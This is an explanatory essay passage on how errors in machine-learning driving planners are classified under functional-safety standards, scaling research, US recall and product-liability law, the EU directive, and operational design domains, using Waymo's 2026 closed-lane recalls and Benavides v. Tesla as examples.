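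Suppose a developer trains the dusk model twice on the same data from different random starting points, and only the first version misjudges the motorcycle. The data cannot be the whole cause, because the second version learned from it too. The developer could release the second version, but it may fail on scenes that the first handled correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered national edition of TR 5469, describes a related problem, in which adding training data to address one risk can weaken the model's handling of another. A developer can therefore eliminate any single failure, as the IEC 61508 definition requires, without reducing the total number.

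### A model without a complete specification

ISO 26262 assumes that developers fully specify a component's behaviour and can check each stage of the work against the previous one. In machine learning, according to TR 5469, the choice of training data and loss function (the quantity that training minimises) replaces the formal specification. An assessor who wants to know why the planner should have waited has no single statement to check.

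Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that what a model learned can differ from what its designers wanted. They argue that ISO 26262 cannot account for a component's inability to comprehend its surroundings, but ISO 21448 can because it covers performance limitations. On this view, a model's errors are insufficiencies, since there was no complete description for the model to violate.

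Part of the missing description may be impossible to write. Salay and colleagues cite the category "pedestrian", which people learn partly from examples and which no list of rules captures completely. Developers can still write partial rules, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

The argument from incomplete specification is weaker for planners than for perception, because traffic law already describes much of what a planner should do. Nobody can fully specify a polite merge in dense traffic, but "do not cross the stop line on red" is clear. If the developer wrote that requirement and the car crosses on red after recognising the signal, the planner has failed in the sense of ISO 26262, even if the rest of its specification is incomplete and whether a rule or a trained network made the choice. The investigator still has to find out whether an abnormal condition caused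 the failure.

Developers can also specify the data. Suppose the model misjudges the same motorcycle at dusk in three projects:

| Data requirement | Recordings collected | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 dusk recordings of motorcycles | 200, and nobody noticed | Fault: the data violates its specification |
| 200 dusk recordings | 200, which turns out to be too few | Specification insufficiency |
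| 2,000 dusk recordings | 2,000, and the model still errs | Performance insufficiency |

The same unsafe merge by a planner may or may not count as a fault, depending only on the project's documents. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 require specifications and coverage measures for training sets, which would stop a developer from avoiding a finding of data faults by writing no data requirements.

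### An error rate, as for hardware

TR 5469 also allows a statistical treatment. Many trained models are deterministic, but their surroundings are so complex that their outputs look probabilistic. Where nobody can prove a core function correct, a developer can derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system and support it with tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls it "a relatively novel approach" to extend the assumptions behind hardware statistics to trained models.

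The calculation is simple. Let s stand for a situation, P(s) for how often it arises in use, and e(s) for the model's result, which is 1 if the model errs and 0 if it does not. The error rate is

p = sum over all s of P(s) × e(s)

This is a real probability, but the chance comes entirely from P(s), the traffic the car happens to meet, because e(s) is the same every time a scene s occurs. A memory chip, by contrast, can fail in any scene.

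Most objections to the hardware comparison follow from this difference. Suppose each of two computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. If both run the same planner, they misread the same headlight at the same moment, so duplication gives no protection against the planner's errors. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity in teams, labelling rules, training data or sensors. It also warns that comparing two models trained on the same source of data will probably not reveal situations missing from that data.

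Errors also cluster, so a correct average error rate can mislead people who often drive in the conditions where a planner fails. Suppose a planner gets 1 merge in 10,000 wrong overall, and every error involves a single headlight at dusk, which occurs in 1 merge in 1,000. The planner then gets 10% of those merges wrong. On an evening route where 1 merge in 20 involves a single headlight at dusk, it gets 1 merge in 200 wrong, which is 50 times the average rate.

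Clustering also weakens tests. A test of 30,000 independent merges without an error supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1 in 10,000. If the merges came from 300 recordings, each cut into 100 nearly identical examples, the test supports only a rate below about 1 in 100.

These objections limit the statistical method, but it still works if the test situations resemble those the car will meet, which TR 5469 names as the method's key assumption, and if the developer reports error rates separately for dangerous groups of situations. TR 5469 also suggests over-representing rare events with severe consequences, so that their frequency in the data reflects their risk. The method also fits the IEC 61508 definition, because a model's error can have a fixed cause while the encounter that triggers it happens by chance. However, a developer cannot tell from a measured error rate of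 1 in 10,000 whether the errors came from mislabelled data or an inadequate sensor.

### What TR 5469 and TS 22440 contain

TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into classes by how well existing functional safety standards apply, without choosing among the three readings. In Class I the standards apply as they stand. In Class II they apply partly, and developers can fill the gap with additional methods. In Class III nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One planner can have components in more than one class. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, so a bug in them is an ordinary software fault, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

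The report also grades how the system uses the AI. A trained planner that makes safety-relevant decisions by itself belongs at level A1, the most demanding. For a Class III model at that level, TR 5469 lists no known way to reduce the risk enough. A developer can move the model to a less demanding level by having separate conventional software perform the safety function, so that the model's errors have less effect on safety.

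The older standard, IEC 61508, was more restrictive. According to Radlak and colleagues, it explicitly recommends against using AI algorithms. TR 5469 notes that its entry on artificial intelligence for fault correction is under review for future editions.

ISO/IEC's planned technical specification TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to set requirements. The joint committee first planned a single document, then replaced it in May 2024 with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI's proposal of the same name, existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry says developers are to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards for their field. ISO/IEC records show that Part 3 was a committee draft when its comment period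 closed on 11 April 2026. TS 22440 is still in development, so assessors cannot yet certify a planner against it.

### Errors that more data can remove

Whichever label engineers choose, they need to know whether an error can be removed. Mohseni and colleagues distinguish model (epistemic) uncertainty, which reflects what the model has not learned, from data (aleatoric) uncertainty. As these terms are usually used, more data reduces model uncertainty, while data uncertainty remains because the same observations can have different outcomes.

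Suppose the car ahead slows down without signalling. In 70% of such cases it turns into a driveway, and in 30% it stops in the lane. Developers commonly score forecasts by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A model that has learned the true proportions scores

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

A model that assumes even odds scores about 0.69. More examples can lower that score by 0.08, but they can't remove the remaining 0.61, because nothing in the scene shows what the driver intends.

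That minimum error applies to the forecast, not to the planner's choice. A planner can slow down until the other driver's intention is clear, which is safe whether or not the driver turns and delays the car by a few seconds. If it speeds up because the driver is more likely to turn, it adds an avoidable error to an unavoidable uncertainty. A developer can attribute the collision to ambiguity only if the safer action was unavailable or had drawbacks that justified the risk.

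The lowest error a planner can reach also depends on its inputs. If they included the other driver's brake lights, some of the ambiguity might disappear. An error can therefore be irreducible with one set of sensors and reducible with another.

### How planning errors fall with data and model size

Waymo has published the most detailed measurements. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, which could include Waymo's own car.

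They varied model size and training length at seven levels of computing effort and recorded the best loss at each level. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples to C^0.44, where C is the computation spent on training. Ten times the computation thus called for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. Loss fell steadily, but the curve flattened, and this formula fitted it much better than a pure power law:

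L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows, and L∞ is the loss that remains. Baniodeh and colleagues leave its cause open. It might be true ambiguity in traffic, but they suspect other causes, chiefly the limited size of the data set, overlap between examples cut from the same recordings 1.5 seconds apart, and the basic scene description given to the models.

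They then adapted the models to follow a route and tested them in 30-second simulated scenarios among replayed and simulated road users. Ten times a second, the planner sampled 128 possible trajectories, picked a central one with some preference for progress, and carried out its first tenth of a second. Because the sampling is random, this planner may not repeat an error exactly, but it will still err often in a scene where most of the samples are wrong. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures again fell towards a constant as training computation grew.

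The experiment is good evidence that scale reduces planning errors, because it held the model's basic design fixed and changed only its scale. Earlier studies often found that better forecasts did not produce better driving, but they compared models that differed in several ways at once. However, the failure count is not a crash rate. Two competent drivers can make different progress through the same junction, so some of the remaining failures may be acceptable driving. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving results.

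The other research they review supports a similar conclusion, with one exception. Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 30,000 hours of data from 23 kinds of scenario and found that performance improved with data volume according to a power law. Adding more data from the rare scenarios improved it significantly. Yao and colleagues (2025) found that their largest models overfitted, learning details of the training set that did not carry over to other data, and warned against scaling past a certain point.

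Waymo's study also found that models trained only on the movements of other road users could still predict the movements of Waymo's own car reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two to three miles of human driving in Waymo's car. Drawing more samples from a small model made it competitive with a larger one, but beyond a certain point the larger model used computing power more efficiently. Some errors may therefore come from the limits of the car's computer rather than from the training data.

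### Showing that an error is a limit

The scaling curves describe averages, and most driving data consists of easy situations such as going straight. A floor in the average loss says little about motorcycles at dusk, where the developer may have only a few hundred examples. To call that error a limit, the developer has to measure the curve for that situation. In a constructed example, the developer retrains the dusk model with more and more recordings and tests it on 10,000 dusk merges each time:

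| Dusk recordings in training | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe merges in the test | 800 | 500 | 350 | 275 |

Each doubling of the training data removes half as many errors as the one before: 300, then 150, then 75. If the pattern continues, more data of the same kind would remove about 75 of the remaining 275 errors, and the count would approach 200. The developer then adds radar, and the count falls to 40. Most of the 200 errors that more data would not remove came from the camera, so the developer could accurately describe them as a limit of a camera-only car, but not as a limit of what a planner can do in traffic.

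Removing the reducible loss can still take a great deal of computation. If that loss shrank in proportion to C^−0.2, where C is the amount of computation and the exponent is invented for illustration, halving it would take 32 times the computation and cutting it to a tenth would take 100,000 times. A developer might reasonably leave such an error in place for now and restrict the car or add a safeguard. But it should then state that it chose not to remove the error because of the resources currently required, and include the measurements behind that choice. It should also repeat the measurements when it adds data, sensors or computing power, because any of these can make the error easier to remove.

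## What recall law and product liability call a defect

A developer that has measured and explained an error and decided to leave it in place may still have to recall the car. In the United States, this duty comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which predates the ISO standards by decades and does not use their categories. People injured by the car can also sue under product liability law, where courts define a defect differently.

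### A defect in performance

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, which now contains the Act, defines a defect to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. The definition is circular, but the word "performance" matters for planners, because a planner can perform badly even when every component works and nobody made a mistake in building it.

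A recall is required only if the defect relates to motor vehicle safety, which the U.S. Code defines as vehicle performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them. Under the Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer must notify the government and the vehicle's owners once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is safety-related. NHTSA can also make that decision itself and order a recall after hearing the manufacturer's arguments. It exempts a manufacturer if it finds the defect inconsequential to safety. *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* also requires the manufacturer to remedy the defect free of charge.

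### How many failures are enough

Congress left it to the courts to define a defect in performance. The leading decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*. General Motors (GM) had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with camper bodies, and argued that a wheel is not defective if it holds up within the weight limits in the owner's manual. The government argued that a large number of failures proves a defect whatever the cause, and the trial judge agreed.

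The appeals court rejected both positions. Under its test, a vehicle or part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as some overloading, but the court excluded failures from age and wear. The government does not have to identify an engineering or manufacturing mistake, because a finding of defect "may be based exclusively on the performance record". Once the government shows a significant number of failures that age and wear do not explain, the court presumes that they happened in normal operation. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption by proving gross abuse that it could not have foreseen.

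A "significant number" of failures is any number that is more than trivial, and it need not be a substantial percentage of the total, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), which applied *Wheels* to another GM car. In *Wheels* the government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures, and a statistician projected that it could have documented 1,503. GM had fitted about 810,000 of the wheels, so even the projected figure was under 0.2%. The *Wheels* court thought this was clearly enough, although it sent the case back for a trial on whether gross overloading was to blame. It also made the threshold depend on the failure rates of comparable parts and on how important the part is to safe operation.

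The court limited what counts as a defect in a way that resembles a design limit. Because the Act refers to "unreasonable" risk, the court read it as requiring a commonsense balance of safety and cost, so manufacturers do not have to build parts that never fail. A wheel that collapses under four times its specified load, and twice any load the maker could realistically expect, is not defective. By the same reasoning, failing to stop for a pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead does not make a planner defective.

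This test does not distinguish a fault from a functional insufficiency. In the earlier example of a merge in front of a motorcycle, the planner could have accepted the gap because of a reversed subtraction, a requirement that omitted motorcycles between lanes, or a speed estimate that was wrong at dusk. ISO 26262 covers only the first. All three would produce the same performance record, and under *Wheels* enough such failures would make the car defective whatever the cause.

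GM's main defence would also be hard to use for a driverless taxi. Nobody overloads a planner, and the passenger does not choose the path, so the company could blame only the surroundings, for instance a contractor who left a gap in a row of cones. GM's lawyer said during the proceedings that everybody knows trucks are overloaded on occasion, and the court used this against GM. A robotaxi company that knows how untidy road works can be would have a similar problem.

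### When the road or the driver may be responsible

A skid, unlike a broken wheel, may not be a failure of the vehicle, and this is why the government lost its next large case against GM, *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1988). Drivers of GM's 1980 X-cars, a line of compact models, complained that the rear wheels locked too early under braking and made the car spin. NHTSA claimed to have more than 4,000 complaints that it was prepared to classify as probable cases.

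The court replied that cars skid for many reasons, including worn tyres, sloping roads and a driver who brakes while turning. NHTSA therefore had to show that the skids happened in circumstances where a car without a defect would not have skidded. Neither side's tests reproduced the problem or found a physical cause for it. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 competing cars, and the X-cars braked as well as the others or better. The number of complaints was also unreliable evidence of a defect. After an estimated 53 million television viewers saw NHTSA's film of an X-car spinning out of control, GM and NHTSA received more reports in two weeks than in the previous three and a half years.

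The court added that NHTSA still did not have to explain the failure in engineering terms, but that a judge may weigh the lack of an explanation against the agency when the evidence is circumstantial.

A planner's entry into a closed lane is stronger evidence of a defect than a skid, but weaker evidence than a broken wheel. A competent driver would not steer between cones into a lane full of workers, but might well enter a closed ramp if the contractor forgot the sign. An automated car, unlike an X-car, records what its sensors registered, so an investigator can replay the approach and check whether the closure was visible. If it was, the road was not responsible, and the government would not have to establish whether a wrong unit, a badly weighted cost term or thin training data sent the car into the lane. The cause of a planner's failure therefore matters in US recall law mainly as evidence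 that the vehicle, and not something outside it, was responsible.

A defect can pose an unreasonable risk even if it has injured few people. In *Pitman Arms*, a 1977 case about steering arms in Cadillacs, GM conceded that the arms broke but argued that they did so only in low-speed manoeuvres such as parking. The court held that the risk was unreasonable because the arms broke while people were driving and the driver always lost control.

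NHTSA applied these decisions to automation in its Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02 (September 2016). The bulletin treats software as motor vehicle equipment, so a defect in software alone can require a recall. It repeats the rule that NHTSA can find a defect without identifying its root cause. To judge whether a risk is unreasonable, NHTSA weighs the likelihood, frequency and severity of the harm, along with any known cause, and gives low frequency less weight when the harm would be serious. The bulletin also warns that a partly automated system may be unreasonably risky if its design does not account for a distracted driver who has to take over. The bulletin is guidance, so a court would still decide by the statute and case law.

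### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's two recalls for closed freeway lanes in 2026 show how the duty to recall works for a planner. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones | Freeway driving restricted until Waymo improves its handling of closures |
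| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway driving restricted again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall | Recall 26E035, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software | Freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more events in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Another three | |
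| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways | Waymo pauses freeway rides in other states too |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall | Recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's June filing with NHTSA reports that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, although it lists only 13 events. Both figures can be right because every car ran software with the same weakness. Copies of a planner do not differ as the wheels in *Wheels* did, where one could be cracked and the next sound, so failures per vehicle is a poor measure of how bad the planner is. Failures per closure encountered would be a better measure, but it would require a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly.

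Waymo left the form's space for the cause empty. Its description of the defect does not specify whether the planner's priorities, the car's perception or both were at fault. An engineer working under ISO 21448 would have to find out which, but the recall did not depend on the answer. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the filing, similarly describing the defect as software that may let a car enter a closed construction zone, and listed the component as self-driving software.

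The cause did matter for the repair. In May Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company could identify and address the root causes. The first filing described the remedy only in general terms. Waymo sent NHTSA an amended filing on 2 July. Besides the changes to recognition, priorities and speed, it describes operational changes that identify planned construction zones in advance and allow more help from remote staff if a car enters one.

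Under these measures, the cars would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles only if they detected that they might be in a construction zone. The advance information about planned closures did not depend on such detection, but it could not cover unannounced closures.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the second recall, 26E086, covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. According to The Straits Times, Waymo describes the problem as unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Waymo had no finished remedy when it filed the recall, so it stopped driving on freeways in the meantime.

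The June remedy did not remove the behaviour, since eleven events occurred in the autumn, but it may have made such events less frequent. Nobody can compare the rates before and after the update without a count of the closures Waymo's cars met, because the company added freeway service in Austin in September. Either the June update left part of the old defect in place, or the new events looked similar but had a different cause. Both possibilities require a recall because the car performs the same way in each, but engineers need to know which is true to decide whether the next update should repair the June changes or add something new.

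On the same day, Waymo filed a recall about officers directing traffic by hand, after one collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software 13 days earlier, on 6 November. A single collision might not have met the "significant number" test in court, but most recalls never reach court. The manufacturer makes its own decision in good faith, and a cautious one will report earlier than a court would require.

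### California's order

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, did not need to find a defect to add a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The DMV pointed to three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and one that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day.

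The permit system reverses the burden of proof. In a recall case that goes to court, the government must prove the defect, whereas in California, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will consider letting them back. Repetition also mattered to the DMV, which pointed out that the November events came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

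Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all driving, and a good record on city streets does not reduce the risk that one particular behaviour poses to a construction worker on Route 101. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also withdrew from freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida.

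### Design defects and warning defects

Recalls, which repair cars, are legally separate from product liability law, which compensates people. Under the U.S. Code, recall remedies add to a person's other rights, and a manufacturer that complies with every federal safety standard can still be liable for damages. In *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit also kept the two separate, refusing to apply the rules on liability for damages to a statute meant to prevent accidents.

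Product liability is mostly state law, and states differ. Many courts use the three kinds of defect in the product liability volume of the American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law published in 1998. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced that risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

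A manufacturing defect seems similar to a fault in ISO 26262, since both are departures from what the developer intended. But the category developed for physical products, where one bottle in a batch might be cracked. A coding mistake is in every copy of the software, so a lawyer might plead the reversed subtraction as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. The omitted motorcycles and the misjudged speed at dusk are design issues, so the injured rider would normally have to show a better alternative design.

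In practice that means comparing costs. In the earlier invented example, adding radar cut the number of unsafe merges from 275 to 40 in every 10,000 at dusk. Suppose radar costs $200 per car, a car makes 500 such merges in its life, and 1 unsafe merge in 10,000 injures someone at a cost of $2 million. Radar then prevents

500 × 0.0235 = 11.75 unsafe merges per car,

or 0.001175 injuries, which are worth $2,350. The alternative design costs far less than the harm it prevents, so a car without radar looks defective. If the car made only 10 such merges in its life, radar would prevent $47 worth of harm, and the same error would look like an acceptable limit. The answer depends on where and when the company lets the car drive, as well as on the planner. A developer's own measurements of what radar or more data would achieve, which support its claim that an error is a limit, can also give the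 injured person's lawyer the alternative design.

Some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The Florida Supreme Court kept this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to make injured people prove an alternative design. The test is awkward to apply to planners because most people have no clear expectation of how well software should judge a headlight at dusk, though they do expect a car to stay out of a lane closed by cones.

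Warnings help only people who can act on them. A notice in an app cannot help a motorcyclist who never saw it. Under the Restatement, a warning is also no substitute for a reasonably safe design. Warning defects matter much more when a human driver shares the driving task.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict on automated driving comes from such a case. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver assistance system that steers and keeps speed while the driver stays responsible. McGee dropped his phone and, with his foot on the accelerator, reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction into a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

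The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention too weakly, and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame, that pressing the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control, and that no car of that time would have prevented the crash. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the manufacturing defect claim but let the design and warning claims go forward.

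On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, which made the company's share about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Nothing in the car had broken, and Tesla had instructed drivers to pay attention. The jury still held the company partly responsible, much as the court in *Wheels* had rejected GM's reliance on the owner's manual. The case is weaker evidence about planners in driverless cars. Juries give no reasons, so it is unclear which of the plaintiffs' criticisms persuaded this one, and other juries need not follow its verdict. The jury also assigned two thirds of the responsibility to a driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator could share the blame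 only with other road users or road contractors.

### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union has one definition of a defect for all its member states. Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

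Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive does not divide defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects, and it does not require the injured person to prove an alternative design. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, and any ability to keep learning after release. It also considers any safety recall, although a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars the use of repairs made after an injury as proof of a defect, so that companies do not hesitate to make them.

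Three changes matter for planners. Software now expressly counts as a product, including software sent over the air. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product through updates remains responsible after the sale, so it can be liable for a defect that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A court must presume a defect if, for example, the company does not disclose evidence that the court ordered, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely.

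The last of these rules resembles the presumption in *Wheels*, since under both a person can win without knowing what went wrong inside the software. It is unsettled whether driving between cones into a closed lane is an "obvious malfunction", because an engineer would say that nothing had malfunctioned.

A product is not defective merely because a better one, including a better software version, came later. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence is narrow for a trained planner, because ISO/PAS 8800 requires a record of the AI system's known insufficiencies, and a company can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered a weakness it has recorded.

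The starting date will also cause arguments, because planner software installed in 2027 on a car sold in 2025 may count as a new product even though the car is an old one.

### Whether "recall" is the right word

Manufacturers object that "recall", the term used in American law, misdescribes what they do. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that using the word for an over-the-air software update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". It suggests that owners must bring their cars back to a dealer. Waymo has pointed out that its recalls are notices of software fixes and do not mean taking cars off the road (Engadget, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). It described the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

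A manufacturer may file a recall after it has fixed every affected car. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that had run software older than its release of 7 November 2024 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). Between 2022 and 2024 such cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least seven times at low speed. Every car had the new software by late December 2024, more than four months before the recall. Waymo owned the whole fleet, so it had no customers to notify.

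A more serious version of the objection is that companies that train planners expect each release to make some errors and the next to make fewer, so if every corrected error were a defect, every release would be a recall. A company that improved its software often would then look worse than one that left its errors alone. Headlines that count recalls do encourage this comparison.

But the Act does not require a recall for every corrected error. It covers defects that pose an unreasonable risk and exempts inconsequential ones, so a planner that brakes more smoothly after an update needs no recall. The company's own description cannot settle whether a recall is needed. Waymo called the collisions with chains and gates "an area for improvement" and, in June 2026, called the closed lanes "an area of improvement", wording that would also fit a smoother lane change.

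NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that the law requires a recall notice even after the repair, for transparency and accountability. The filings let outsiders check a company's work. Because Waymo had to report the dates of the events, the update and the return to freeways, anyone can see that cars entered closed lanes again about three months after the June remedy reached the last car. NHTSA's inquiry into the school-bus recall likewise starts from a remedy Waymo had put on record.

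The objection to the word "recall" is therefore fair, but it is a weak argument against the duty that comes with one. Congress could call a remote repair a "safety update notice" without losing much, provided that the company still had to describe the defect, date it and report the remedy. In November the old meaning of "recall" also fitted Waymo's situation better than the company's description of routine refinement, because Waymo had no update ready and had taken its cars off the freeways.

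## Operating limits, and when a declared limit is accepted

Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain (ODD) by taking them off the freeways, without changing the planner. Developers also use the ODD before release to declare what a system cannot do. If the ODD excludes snow, nobody expects the planner to merge well in snow. After a bad merge in a snowstorm, an investigator would ask why the car was driving in snow.

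### How an ODD is written

SAE International's standard J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) and the levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the level of Waymo's taxis, the system needs no human backup inside its ODD.

An ODD can restrict the environment, geography and time of day, and require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. Developers often fill it in from a checklist. The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) both sort conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environment, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as traffic and the car's own speed. Numerical limits are easier to check after a crash, because a rain gauge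 can show whether more than 10 millimetres fell in an hour, while lawyers can dispute what counts as "light rain".

In a constructed example, the developer of a driverless taxi writes part of its ODD like this:

| Condition | Limit | How the car knows | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped streets and freeways in one city | Map and satellite position | Plan no route beyond the edge |
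| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour | Forecasts, wipers, lidar | Leave the freeway, then park |
| Visibility | At least 150 m | Measured camera and lidar range | Slow down, then park |
| Standing water | No deeper than 5 cm | Cameras, lidar, flood reports | Stop before the water and turn back |

The limit on which roads the car may use is the easiest to keep, because the edge of the map is fixed and the car can always determine its position. A limit on rain is harder, because rain can start in the middle of a trip. A limit on standing water is the hardest, because the water hides the road, and a camera that detects it may not be able to distinguish a depth of 5 centimetres from one of 50.

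An ODD also changes how an investigator classifies a failure. In the earlier example, keeping the car off motorways at dusk turned the planner's trouble with a motorcycle's headlight into a design limit. If a car merges in front of a motorcycle at dusk anyway, the reason could be any of these:

- The car's clock was an hour wrong, which is a fault under ISO 26262.
- A thunderstorm made it dark at four in the afternoon, and the developers had defined dusk by the clock when they should have used light. This is a specification insufficiency.
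- The car measured the light, but its sensor misread the storm. This is a performance insufficiency.

Each time, the developer had already declared the weakness with headlights, so it has to correct only the mechanism that should have kept the car off the motorway.

### What assessors ask of a declared limit

Several documents deal with ODDs, but only some are binding in themselves. UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers the safety case for vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Both are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles and UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways, bind manufacturers that seek approval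 under them.

None of these documents sets out a single test for accepting a limit. Together, they call for the developer to state the limit precisely and to build a system that detects when it is reaching the limit and then safely stops or hands over control. Where people share the driving, the developer must also not lead them to expect more than the system can do.

A declared limit must first be precise. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer has to set the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD) as measurable limits. UL 4600 goes further and calls for the developer to argue that the description is complete enough, including for rare conditions. If an ODD covers rain and fog but omits smoke, an assessor can't tell whether a crash in wildfire smoke happened inside it.

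The EU regulation requires the system to recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), anticipate leaving it, and respond when a condition no longer holds. This is difficult because if the system misses a pedestrian in fog, the planner receives the same description as it would for an empty road. The system therefore needs an independent sign that its perception has degraded, such as a drop in the distance at which it can detect lane markings.

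UN Regulation 157 is the most specific about leaving the ODD. The system asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it waits at least ten seconds in ordinary cases and then begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a speed of v metres per second, that takes

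d = 10v + v²/8 metres

At 60 km/h the distance is about 200 metres, and at 130 km/h it is about 525 metres. A camera that recognises cones 200 metres away therefore detects them too late at motorway speed, so the car has to get information about planned roadworks from a map or a notice. The regulation also covers unplanned events, such as roadworks missing from the map, bad weather and an approaching emergency vehicle. In these cases the system issues the request as soon as it detects the event, and the car has to manage the situation itself in the meantime.

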